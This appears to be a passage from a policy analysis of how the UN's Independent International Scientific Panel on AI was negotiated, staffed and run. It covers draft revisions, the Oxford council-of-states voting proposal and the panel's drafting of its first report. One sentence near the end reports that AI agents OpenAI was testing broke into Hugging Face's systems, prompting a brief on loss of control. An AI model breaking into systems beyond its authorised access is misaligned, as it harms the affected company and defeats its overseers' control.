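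This arrangement lasted 20 days, until the second revision, published on 4 June as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), omitted both bodies. The Secretary-General would issue an open call for candidates and recommend a "closed list" of 40, which the General Assembly would then appoint. He would give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. In place of the Plenary, the panel would update the Assembly once a year and "hear views". The second revision also dropped the duty of the Global Dialogue's co-chairs to pass on suggestions, which the first revision had kept.

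In the letter that accompanied rev2, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), wrote that the negotiation was entering its final stage. They planned to move soon to a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. But Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called rev2 "a clear regression". The organisation, which had signed the April letter, had liked the Appointment Committee and thought the new way of choosing members gave states too much control. It reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft either, because they wanted member states to come first in the governance of AI.

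The later texts moved slightly towards the developing countries' position. The third revision, dated 24 June, raised the number of Assembly discussions to as many as two a year, the same frequency as the abandoned Plenary. It no longer described the Secretary-General's list as "closed". It also barred UN employees from the panel, limited the panel to two members of any one nationality, and restored the working groups, which the second revision had left out.

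The fourth revision, dated 17 July, dropped the reference to nominations from member states and applied the limit of two to people with the same affiliation, not the same nationality. The Secretary-General would instead take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put this text under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day.

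The General Assembly adopted the resolution almost six weeks later, on 26 August, with further changes. At least one government had probably objected, since there would otherwise have been no reason to reopen the text. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), again requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", but omits the phrase "and other nominations", which had followed these words in rev2 and rev3. The limit of two now covers both nationality and affiliation.

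| Text | Outside input on topics | Choice of members | Governments' say on the panel's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Global Dialogue may suggest areas | Open nominations, with a selection committee | None, apart from the Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Dialogue's co-chairs pass on suggestions | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 | None directly; elected individuals "contribute" |
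| Rev1, 15 May | Dialogue's co-chairs pass on suggestions; Plenary gives input | Appointment Committee, half of it elected by the Plenary | Plenary on AI, twice a year |
| Rev2, 4 June | No specific channel | Secretary-General proposes a closed list, Assembly appoints | One Assembly discussion a year |
| Rev3, 24 June | No specific channel | Secretary-General proposes a list; two per nationality at most | Up to two Assembly discussions a year |
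| Rev4, 17 July | No specific channel | As before, without the reference to state nominations; two per affiliation at most | Up to two Assembly discussions a year |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | No specific channel | State nominations restored; two per nationality or affiliation at most | Up to two Assembly discussions a year |

### What the resolution leaves to governments

Under resolution 79/325, governments have most of their influence before the panel starts work. They can nominate candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. After that, they can speak to the co-chairs in the Assembly's discussions. The resolution sets a maximum of two discussions a year but no minimum, and it doesn't require the panel to respond. Governments can also comment on the annual report at the Global Dialogue, after the panel has finished it.

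The panel can still get advice, because it may "consult informally with external experts". Unlike with an advisory body, the panel decides whom to ask and when, and a government can't insist on being consulted.

No draft from the zero draft onwards gave governments or anyone else outside the panel the power to approve its text. From rev1 onwards the drafts described the annual document as a "summary report", so there is no separate short version for governments to review line by line. Governments protected themselves by restricting the mandate. The report must be "non-prescriptive", a condition that the co-facilitators added in rev2, and the whole resolution excludes military uses of AI. Governments that worry about what scientists might recommend have less need for a role in the panel's work if it is not allowed to make recommendations.

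Governments can also change the arrangement. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms continue during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. In March 2025, the Group of 77 opposed such a review, but the group could now use it to ask again for a plenary.

### The conflict-of-interest clause

The rule on conflicts of interest changed twice. The zero draft required candidates for both committees to provide "full disclosure" of financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, but only at nomination. The civil society coalition asked for disclosure to continue throughout a member's term.

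Rev2 included a disclosure clause, but it had become voluntary. In it, the General Assembly "encourages" candidates to disclose their interests, both on nomination and "on an ongoing basis". Rev3 replaced "encourages" with "requires", and the requirement survived into the resolution. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists this among the changes that strengthened the panel's governance. The resolution thus restored the zero draft's obligation to disclose and extended it beyond nomination.

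Rev2 covered "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest", but from rev3 onward the text refers only to "all conflicts of interest". The shorter wording gives a candidate more room to decide that a research grant from an AI company isn't a conflict, whereas the longer wording might have required the candidate to declare it as a perceived one.

The resolution doesn't specify who should examine the declarations or what should follow from them. It requires voluntary contributions to the panel to be made public, but not the declarations. Rev1's Appointment Committee would have been an obvious body to check candidates' interests. Without it, the task falls by default to the Secretary-General's staff, who also draw up the list.

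### The positions of developing and richer countries

At the start, developing countries publicly sought much more than a limited channel for guidance. Their proposed plenary of governments and elected Bureau would have put member states in charge of the panel's direction, even with independent scientists in the working groups. The Group of 77 didn't specify whether the plenary would also approve reports. Its comparison with the IPCC suggests that the plenary might have done so, but approval would have been difficult to combine with the annual reports and quarterly digests the group also wanted.

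The group had a reasonable case for a formal role. Many of its members have few AI researchers and little influence over the companies that build AI systems, so a panel chosen purely on scientific reputation could easily reflect the concerns of a few rich countries. A formal role would have given these governments some assurance that the panel would look at their problems. The group also asked for fellowships or training programmes to help developing countries take part, like those the IPCC and IPBES already offer.

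Rev1 included a plenary that could give input, a smaller version of what the Group of 77 wanted, but the adopted resolution left it out. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the group said that it had shown "considerable flexibility". It listed participation in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework" among the points it had pressed throughout. Iran, a member of the group, more bluntly regretted the loss of "a plenary mechanism to ensure meaningful intergovernmental engagement with the panel" and of the central role of member states in nominations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025).

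Richer countries stressed the panel's independence. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the Assembly that scientific independence had been a priority from the beginning. The United Kingdom wanted members to act independently of governments and to be chosen on merit. It also put on record its interpretation that the limit of two members per nationality was only for geographic balance, and gave no country a slot and no delegation "a role in designating members". Iran, which had just accepted the same paragraph as the United Kingdom, told the meeting that the choice of members must stay "firmly under the authority of Member States".

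The United States was concerned about the UN's power over governments. Its delegate described the panel as a non-binding, independent scientific process and rejected attempts by global bodies to gain "undue influence" over AI governance. The British and Europeans were more concerned about governments' power over the scientists, but either concern could lead a delegation to oppose a plenary.

Richer countries still accepted some channels for government influence when they joined the consensus on a resolution that includes state nominations and Assembly discussions. The two sides also agreed that independent scientists should carry out the assessments, but disagreed about who should choose and supervise those scientists.

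### Why the committee disappeared

CADE's summary of rev1 gives no reason for dropping the Advisory Committee, and none of the nine delegations that spoke after the Assembly adopted the resolution mentioned the committee. Most of the bargaining took place in private. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complains in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that companies, academics and civil society groups were invited to only two sessions in eight months, each a couple of hours long.

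The committee was probably dropped because it suited neither side. The Group of 77 had asked for a body whose members would represent their governments, but the committee's members would have had to speak for themselves. Those who cared most about independence probably disliked that the General Assembly would elect the 40 members, who might then help write the report. The timing fits this explanation, since the Group of 77 set out its demands five days before the zero draft, and rev1 contained a plenary. Iran's speech in August fits it too, because the delegate regretted losing the plenary but not the committee. But this is an inference from public positions, and no negotiator confirms it in these documents.

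The vague description of the committee's role probably contributed to its removal too, but can't fully explain it. Governments could have clarified the role during the five rounds of talks on the zero draft if they had wanted to keep the committee.

Simplicity and cost are weaker explanations for this step. Rev1 reduced the panel from 60 people to 40, but it also added an appointment committee and a new subsidiary of the General Assembly, which were unlikely to make the arrangement simpler or cheaper. These reasons make more sense for rev2, which removed both bodies and told the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources". The UN was short of money, and in August the British delegate was still complaining that member states didn't know what the resolution would cost. Officials could estimate only part of the cost, $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding the members'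 travel. Holding a plenary twice a year would have added to that. But the dispute over governments' role gave some delegations a reason to remove the Plenary regardless of its cost.

In a sense, the negotiators merged the zero draft's two committees, the government-elected Advisory Committee and the appointed Expert Committee, into a single panel that writes the report on its own. Like the proposed Advisory Committee, the panel has 40 members, and the General Assembly has the final say on who they are. As with the Expert Committee, the Secretary-General selects the candidates, and the members control the text.

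## The Oxford proposal for a council of states that could amend the report

On 28 April, while governments were still discussing the zero draft, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed giving the draft's Advisory Committee far more power. It would have replaced the committee's 40 elected individuals with 40 elected governments, which could change the wording of the panel's yearly report and would have to approve the final version. None of the later negotiating texts adopted the idea, but the paper describes the voting rules in enough detail to work out who could have changed what in the report.

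### Governments, experts and working groups

The General Assembly would elect 40 states to the "AI Advisory Council" for three-year terms. Morse and colleagues suggested reserving three or four seats for each region and filling the rest in an open election. They also wanted an informal norm that the countries leading in AI always have a seat. The council would meet three times a year.

An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would meet monthly and write the annual report. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would take open applications and present a slate of candidates to the council. Current employees of governments or companies could not serve, nor could anyone who earns significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could. This is much stricter than the duty to disclose interests that the UN eventually adopted. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40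 members have their main job at a big American technology company, and the Oxford rule would have excluded all four. The paper doesn't explain whether university professors, who are state employees in many countries, would count as working for the government.

Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would do most of the reading. They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to AI for countries and workers that lack it, and its use for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A member of the Expert Committee would chair each group, and an established organisation would supply the vice-chair. For the group on capabilities and risks, Morse and colleagues proposed the UK's AI Safety Institute, because it already ran the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

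Each working group would report every six months and could issue shorter reports on urgent topics. It could publish a draft as soon as its members agreed, and a final version after consulting the Expert Committee. The council would have no say over any of these reports, so if governments changed a sentence in the annual report, readers could look up what the working group had written.

### What the council could do

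The council would approve the slate of experts, have a say in any budget and approve the annual report. Any member state could add a dissenting footnote on its own, but the experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council supported an amendment.

Calling the council "advisory" is misleading, because these powers would make it a governing body. Report writers can decline advice, but the Expert Committee would have to accept the council's amendments even if it thought the evidence contradicted the new wording. It also couldn't issue the official report without the council's approval. Morse and colleagues modelled the council on two bodies that govern their organisations. One is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets safety standards for it. The other is the Council of the International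 Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets rules for air transport.

Morse and colleagues ruled out having council members help write the report, because the members would represent governments. In this respect, the council is closer to an ordinary advisory body than the zero draft's committee was.

The council's vote on the experts could influence the text before anyone proposed an amendment. Experts would serve for two years and could then be eligible for another term. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that the council would also approve renewals. If so, an expert who wanted to stay would have a reason to avoid annoying governments. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

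### The arithmetic of a two-thirds vote

If all 40 states vote, an amendment needs 27 votes to reach two-thirds, so 14 states can block a change to the experts' wording. This is a fairly high barrier, because a government that dislikes a sentence has to find 26 others that want the same new wording.

The same threshold applies to approval of the whole report, where it works against the experts. The report fails if 14 states vote no, so a group too small to change a sentence by itself can threaten to block it. Suppose 14 states insist on a change, and the other 26 prefer the original but would rather have an amended report than none. If 13 of those 26 vote for the change, it reaches 27 votes, although only about a third of the council wanted it.

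A state's threat to block a report won't always be believable, because the state would lose the parts it likes and other governments would know whom to blame. But a government that would be happy with no report at all gives up nothing by voting against it.

Morse and colleagues don't explain what would happen after a refusal. The experts could presumably revise and resubmit the report, but the council would meet only three times a year, and the report would be due in time for the Global Dialogue. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a rejected proposal can't be reconsidered for four months unless two-thirds of the voting governors agree, which would be a long delay for an annual report. One solution would be to let the Expert Committee publish its own text, without the council's endorsement, if the council had not approved a version by a set date.

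The paper also leaves open how to count abstentions. At the IAEA, governors who abstain count as not voting, and a valid meeting requires a quorum of two-thirds of the governors. The numbers for a 40-member council under the same rules would be as follows.

| Situation | Votes needed to amend or approve | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 states vote | 27 | 14 |
| All 40 attend, and 10 abstain | 20 | 11 |
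| Only 27 attend, and all of them vote | 18 | 10 |

If the council instead required two-thirds of all its members, it would always need 27 votes, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. This would make it harder to amend the experts' sentences, but also harder to approve the report.

The Group of 77 has 134 members, about 69 percent of the UN's 193. A council that mirrored the General Assembly would give them about 28 of the 40 seats, just enough to rewrite any sentence if they all voted together. The other 12 states could stop them only if two of the 28 joined them. A bloc with members as different as Singapore and Chad would seldom agree on the wording of a technical finding, but it would be more likely to vote together on sentences about who benefits from AI and who pays for it.

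### The test sentence in the council

Suppose the working group on capabilities and risks writes "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities" in its half-yearly report. Under the Oxford design, experts should include all credible positions, so the report might also describe the work of researchers who think safeguards are improving. The Expert Committee then copies the sentence into its draft of the annual report. The committee has to agree on that draft by consensus, so one expert could hold up the sentence, although no single government could do so later.

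A government that objects to a sentence can add a footnote without approval. The footnote resembles the note that a member of the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel may add, except that it would come from the government. To change the text, the government can propose an amendment such as "Some safeguards are not keeping pace". Another government might propose deleting the sentence. The IAEA's board votes first on the amendment furthest from the original, so a council with the same rule would vote on the deletion first.

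If nine states vote for the deletion and 20 for "some", both amendments fail and the sentence stays as the experts wrote it. But the council still has to vote on the whole report, which also fails if 14 of the 20 states that wanted "some" vote against it. To avoid this, seven of the states that opposed the change could agree to it, which would bring the amendment to 27 votes, enough to pass. The experts' wording is therefore safe only if fewer than 14 states would vote against a report that contains it.

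If the council adds "some" to a sentence in the annual report, the working group's report still has the original, and a journalist could print the two side by side. The risk of embarrassment would discourage some amendments, but the original wording wouldn't help a minister who reads only the annual report.

Governments could also make the sentence more alarming. If 27 of them preferred "Safeguards are failing", the experts would have no right to refuse, even if there were no evidence for the stronger claim. Morse and colleagues could have limited this power by requiring the Expert Committee to confirm that each amendment fits the evidence.

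### The case for giving states a vote

The main argument for the council is that governments are more likely to use a report they have approved. Morse and colleagues expected member states' support to bring the report more publicity and more influence on policy. Seats would rotate, so countries with few AI specialists would also serve on the council. The experts would still write the first draft and, in most cases, the final version.

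The second argument is speed. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, one government can hold up a sentence indefinitely. Morse and colleagues thought this unsuitable for a panel that had to report every year, especially on a wider range of subjects than any traditional scientific panel covers. A two-thirds vote lets the council act despite a few objectors, who can record their position in footnotes. Morse and colleagues compared this with treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while declaring that it doesn't accept particular paragraphs.

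A defender of the council could add that governments will try to influence an important report whatever the rules are. Without a formal channel, they can lobby individual scientists in private or ignore the result. In the council, a government would have to explain its objection to 39 others and persuade most of them.

These are good arguments against requiring consensus, but voting would somewhat weaken governments' buy-in. A government outvoted 27 to 13 could disown a sentence more easily than one that had agreed to it, and the footnotes would give it a place to do so. The council would also leave 153 UN members without a seat in any given term, whereas the plenary that the Group of 77 wanted would have seated them all.

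A seat on the council would also not guarantee the support of the countries that matter most for AI. The General Assembly appointed the actual panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Desmarais, 2026). A government that opposes the panel's existence is unlikely to accept its findings just because it had one vote in 40 on the wording.

The proposal had little chance in the negotiations. According to Oweke, richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. They were unlikely to accept a council that could amend the panel's report.

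### Nuclear and aviation precedents

Morse and colleagues argued that a similar structure had worked well for two other advanced technologies, nuclear energy and civil aviation. These precedents support their ideas about who should sit on the council and how it should appoint experts, but offer weaker support for letting governments amend scientific findings.

The IAEA's board is a good precedent for the council's membership. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, and to the most advanced country in any region that has none of the ten. The agency's full membership then elects 22 more, mostly by region. The council would have a similar mix of leading countries and regional representatives, but its leading countries would depend on an informal norm for their seats rather than the written guarantee the IAEA provides.

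The aviation precedent fits the appointment of experts. ICAO's 36-member Council appoints the 19 members of the Air Navigation Commission from government nominees. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page, the commissioners act independently and don't represent the states that nominated them. This supports the claim that governments can choose experts without directing their work, although ICAO relies on the commissioners' own restraint. Morse and colleagues would also bar current government employees from serving as experts.

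The IAEA and ICAO both have voting rules that differ from those the council would have. Morse and colleagues cited the IAEA as a body that requires a two-thirds majority for important matters. Its rules list these matters, including the budget and the appointment of the Director General, and leave most other decisions to a simple majority. Safety standards aren't on the list, so unless the board has added them, 18 votes on the 35-member board would be enough to approve them if everyone voted. ICAO is a closer match because adopting the technical annexes that contain its standards requires a two-thirds vote of its Council.

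The more serious difference is that these bodies vote on standards, which are rules about what people should do, rather than on findings. Governments' votes can make a standard valid, because a rule for aircraft works when countries agree to follow it, but they can't make a finding true. For example, governments can set the amount of radiation a hospital worker may receive in a year, but the number of cancers that dose will cause doesn't depend on their vote.

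Nuclear governance already separates scientific assessment from standard-setting. According to a United Nations working group on nuclear power in space, experts from member states drafted the IAEA's standards, committees of senior regulators reviewed them, and all member states could comment. The IAEA's board approved only the higher-level standards, and more detailed guides could be published without its vote. The drafters relied on UNSCEAR and other specialist bodies for the science. UNSCEAR, whose reports need no government approval, is a closer counterpart to a scientific panel on AI than the IAEA's board is.

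The General Assembly also passes resolutions that acknowledge UNSCEAR's reports, which gives them some political backing without changing their text. Pouget and colleagues doubted that such light involvement would be enough for AI. They noted that radiation science is fairly stable and that UNSCEAR avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. Only 31 countries sit on the committee. AI is changing faster and more closely tied to countries' economic and security interests, so governments have more reason to demand a say.

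Aviation also provides little evidence that a council of states can work quickly. ICAO usually takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard. Most of that time may go into technical work and consultation, but an AI panel would have to fit those into its yearly schedule too.

Part of the proposed panel's work resembles setting standards. Morse and colleagues wanted the group on capabilities and risks to agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds for judging AI systems. A threshold depends partly on how much danger people are willing to accept, and governments have a good claim to decide that. The proposal could have let the council amend thresholds and definitions but only comment on findings. Instead, it applies the same voting rule to the whole annual report.

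### The industry and civil society councils

The Expert Committee would also consult two smaller councils, one for industry and one for civil society. They would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft from an early stage. Unlike the council of states, they would be strictly advisory, because the committee could ignore their comments.

The industry council would include large AI developers, smaller firms, and companies that build applications or use AI in their own work. Morse and colleagues argued that companies know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and would share more of that knowledge in regular meetings. Civil society groups would contribute evidence of harm to marginalised people, which companies and governments may miss.

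Either council could add a footnote to the annual report only if its members agreed unanimously, while a government could add one alone. The unanimity rule would stop one company from using the report to advertise its position and would give readers good reason to take a council's footnotes seriously, but it would also make those footnotes rare. If the rest of the industry council wanted to dispute the sentence about safeguards, a single company that sells safety tools or thinks its competitors are careless could block the footnote. The civil society council might have even more trouble agreeing, because a digital rights group and a group worried about human extinction often have different priorities.

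Industry could also take part through the working groups, each of which could include up to three experts with ties to companies or civil society. In a group of 15 to 20, company staff could hold up to a fifth of the seats, and unlike members of the industry council, they would help write the reports. Morse and colleagues don't explain who would choose the members of the two councils. A company left out of both could reasonably complain that its competitors had seen the draft first.

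### A UN report with governments and a separate one without them

Pouget and colleagues had proposed two reports in an August 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford initiative: a UN report written with governments and an annual assessment by independent scientists. Trager co-wrote both papers, though the earlier one included a caveat that not every contributor agreed with every point.

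The two plans differ on whether one organisation can do everything. Pouget and colleagues warned that a single UN process with too many goals risked "a muddled outcome that falls short on all scores". They saw value in the slow negotiations themselves, because officials who had argued over the evidence would later meet in other talks on AI. They also admitted that the IPCC might be too ambitious a model, since similar bodies founded after it had attracted less support. The Oxford council was meant to get both political approval and a yearly report from the same panel.

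Under the two-report plan, scientists could publish the sentence "Safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities" in the annual assessment, and no government could change it. Governments would then negotiate their own version for the UN report, possibly years later, when safeguards and capabilities had changed. A government could quote whichever version it preferred, but readers would know which one governments had negotiated.

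Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to stay connected. The UN could formally request the independent assessment each year, and the two bodies could share advisers or staff. But they warned against tying the independent report's publication to the UN's schedule or pressing its authors to match the UN's findings. The Oxford plan goes further. Morse and colleagues wanted the British institute in the UN working group partly so that the two reports could be combined if people wished. A combined annual report would have to pass the council of states, which could then amend the independent scientists' work.

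The independent report would also need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They found weaknesses in all three. The OECD, for instance, has the most experience with yearly technical reports, but China is not a member.

### A scientific board to check the panel's work

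The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden proposed that the advisers be scientists. It submitted its plan in February 2025 in response to a UN questionnaire, before the zero draft existed. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) recommended a panel of 35 to 50 experts and a Scientific Advisory Board for "oversight and peer review". Candidates could nominate themselves or be nominated by governments or scientific societies, and an independent ethics committee would examine their conflicts of interest. Governments would have no role in approving the text.

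A scientific board would handle the test sentence differently from a council of states. Its members would ask how the authors had compared safeguards with capabilities and whether they had missed any studies. A government with good evidence could try to bring it to the board's attention, but the board would disregard the government's dislike of the sentence. This could make the report more credible, but it would give less assurance to governments that want the panel to take up their concerns.

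The submission is too brief to show how much power the board would have. "Peer review" normally means comments that authors must consider, but "oversight" could include the right to stop a report. Dignum and colleagues don't specify who would appoint the board or settle a disagreement between it and the panel. The workload would also be heavy, because they want seven kinds of output, from quarterly reports on good practice to rapid briefings on urgent developments.

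The Oxford proposal would also have the panel do far more than assess research. The panel would recommend policies, audit AI safety frameworks and serve as an "AI Accountability Board" that resolved disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination and intellectual property. Scientific reviewers can check whether a finding follows from the evidence, but they have no special authority to decide copyright disputes. Governments would probably demand some control over a panel that made such decisions.

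## How the United Nations panel works without an advisory committee

Nobody outside the UN panel has a formal right to comment on its drafts. The 40 members choose their own topics, review each other's work and settle their own disagreements.

| Function | Who performs it | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | The Secretary-General draws up a list, and the General Assembly appoints | Nominate candidates and vote on the whole list |
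| Choosing topics | The panel | Make suggestions in the Assembly and the Global Dialogue |
| Reviewing drafts | The panel | Nothing formal |
| Settling the final text | The panel | Nothing formal |
| Presenting the findings | The two co-chairs | Question them in public |

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN held an open call for qualified people anywhere to apply from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, then reviewed the applications, according to a report by the news agency Xinhua, *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members* (2026). The UN lists expertise as the main criterion, along with a balance of disciplines, regions and genders and "due consideration" of governments' nominations. It doesn't say how many successful candidates had government nominations,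 so outsiders can't tell how much a nomination helped.

All three reviewing bodies do their own AI work. Oweke describes UN agencies as competing over mandates and donors' money, and says governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. Sorting applicants goes beyond that kind of help. An official who helps narrow 2,600 names to a shortlist probably has more influence over the panel's make-up than a government that votes on the last 40.

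Secretary-General António Guterres announced his list of candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, and the General Assembly appointed all of them eight days later. The Assembly held a vote only because the United States asked for one. The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate objected to the panel itself, not to any candidate. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The UN summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

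Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank and the chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Ukrainian delegate saw a potential conflict of interest. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without opposing the other 39 experts, and it abstained.

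The power to appoint is formally much stronger than an advisory body's right to comment on candidates, but it was hard to use in practice. If a majority had rejected the list, the UN would have had no panel five months before the first report was due. The members now serve until 11 February 2029, and governments will not vote on them again before then.

The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Some work far from the country they are listed under. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists posts at American universities or companies for the members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two professors on the panel, the most the resolution allows from one institution. Maria Ressa, the co-chair, described many of her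 colleagues as "hybrid", people who live in one country but move between several. They may know their home countries well, but regional balance by nationality does not guarantee a balance of local experience.

### Who decides what the panel studies

The members chose the subjects of the first report themselves. They set up seven working groups, covering:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
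- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told governments that the whole panel had picked these themes for their importance to policy. Each member then ranked the groups and joined the one that best suited their expertise.

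Governments had their first chance to question the co-chairs on 19 June 2026, in one of the Assembly discussions that resolution 79/325 provides for. Four groups of countries, 30 individual countries and the Holy See spoke, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Countries' microphones cut out after three minutes. Many countries wanted the panel to concentrate on the gap between those that have AI and those that don't. India warned that risks should not become the panel's only focus, and the United Arab Emirates asked about people with disabilities and humanitarian work.

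The European Union made the most specific requests, proposing nine topics for thematic briefs, the short papers that the panel may publish between its annual reports. Ressa responded with a list of topics that the members had already discussed. Both lists included the environment and child safety, but these are obvious choices, so the overlap doesn't show that either side influenced the other.

None of this could have done much to change the first report, which came out 12 days later. Bengio was already talking about the members' final sign-off in the past tense, so governments were commenting on a text they hadn't seen and that was almost certainly finished. Any suggestion they made would have had to wait for a later brief or the 2027 report.

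The Group of 77 asked whether the panel's report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped that the report's recommendations would be practical. Bengio replied that the panel doesn't make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has left room for governments to give it stronger direction on topics. In its July report, the panel promised to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". "Set" is a surprisingly strong word for a body that guards its independence. The panel probably meant collective decisions, such as a new Assembly resolution, rather than a request from one delegation. The scientists would still decide the findings on any topic they accepted. But the panel's 40 experts work part-time, and a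 long enough list of assigned tasks could leave them no time for a subject that governments would prefer to avoid.

The first thematic brief shows how fast the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can move when it makes its own decisions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". Loss of control was not among the topics that Ressa had listed in June. An advisory committee with a month to comment might easily have made the panel miss the date. It might also have found mistakes, and Oweke notes that briefs already receive less scientific scrutiny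 than annual reports.

### Three months, one meeting in Madrid and a final sign-off

The July report came three months after the panel's first meeting, and Ressa told journalists that the members spent only about a month and a half of that time writing it. The UN had announced an annual report for July, but the members decided they could manage only a preliminary one. Bengio now describes the 2027 report as the first annual report.

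The panel's members met in person once, in Madrid in April, and otherwise worked online. Most had two or three meetings a week, one with their working group, one with the whole panel and, if they had volunteered for it, one with the editorial group. Each working group had a facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text. The editorial group, which had at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about wording. The panel had agreed unanimously that any member could attend any of these meetings and read any group's drafts.

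In Madrid, the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong disagreement with a statement threatened to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the final text and give it a "go" or "no-go". A member who gave a "no-go" could not block the report but could have the disagreement stated at the end of it, an option nobody used.

The UN panel's procedure for dissent resembles that of the International AI Safety Report, where a government's nominee may add a note after losing an argument, but the UN panel gives this right to its authors. Because authors have months to change the text, the absence of dissent is better evidence of agreement than it would be among outside advisers who saw one or two drafts.

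It is still hard to judge how much the members agreed. The report's disclaimer describes "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". At the launch, however, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN transcript. Bengio had told the Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about things on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. These descriptions are consistent if all 40 members accepted the report as a whole and most of them accepted each sentence. But readers cannot find out how many members supported a particular sentence.

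### No sign of outside review

The panel doesn't appear to have sent the draft to any outside reviewers. The July report lists its authors, donors and staff but no reviewers, and it describes itself as laying a foundation for consultation with external experts. In June, Bengio spoke of "potentially setting up a mechanism" for such consultation. Individual members may have asked colleagues for advice, since the resolution allows informal consultation, but the panel reports no organised round of comments.

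Three people who were not panel members helped to edit and draft the report. It also credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO, the ITU and the UN's human rights office, but doesn't describe what they did. In June the British delegate asked how panellists and non-panellists had divided the drafting, but the co-chairs didn't answer that part of the question.

The members checked each other's work, and a group that includes a physicist, a philosopher, an economist and a journalist will notice things that a group of computer scientists would miss. But by the end they had spent months agreeing on the text, and a fresh reader can see errors that they no longer noticed. In the disclaimer, for instance, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unanimous" must have been the intended word. The list of references includes the 2026 International AI Safety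 Report twice. These slips are harmless, but they suggest that outside review would have been worthwhile.

Bengio justified keeping governments out of the drafting by saying that facts and preferences are different things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He told journalists at the launch that people who had watched governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to separate science from policy. This is a good argument against letting governments approve the text, but not against letting them or anyone else submit comments that the panel is free to reject. Lack of time better explains why there was no review in 2026.

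### Safeguards against outside instructions

The members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and are subject to UN regulations on the conduct and accountability of such experts. In that role, each has promised in writing not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. A member can cite this promise when refusing instructions from a minister, but members still have their existing views and know that an employer or a government at home will read what they write.

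The panel's findings are also "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN's description of the panel, and the secretariat provides substantive help only when the panel asks for it. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content, but as part of the secretariat they had to share what they produced. UN officials could therefore see drafts but had no right to change them.

Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to make the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is also the Secretary-General's envoy on digital technology.

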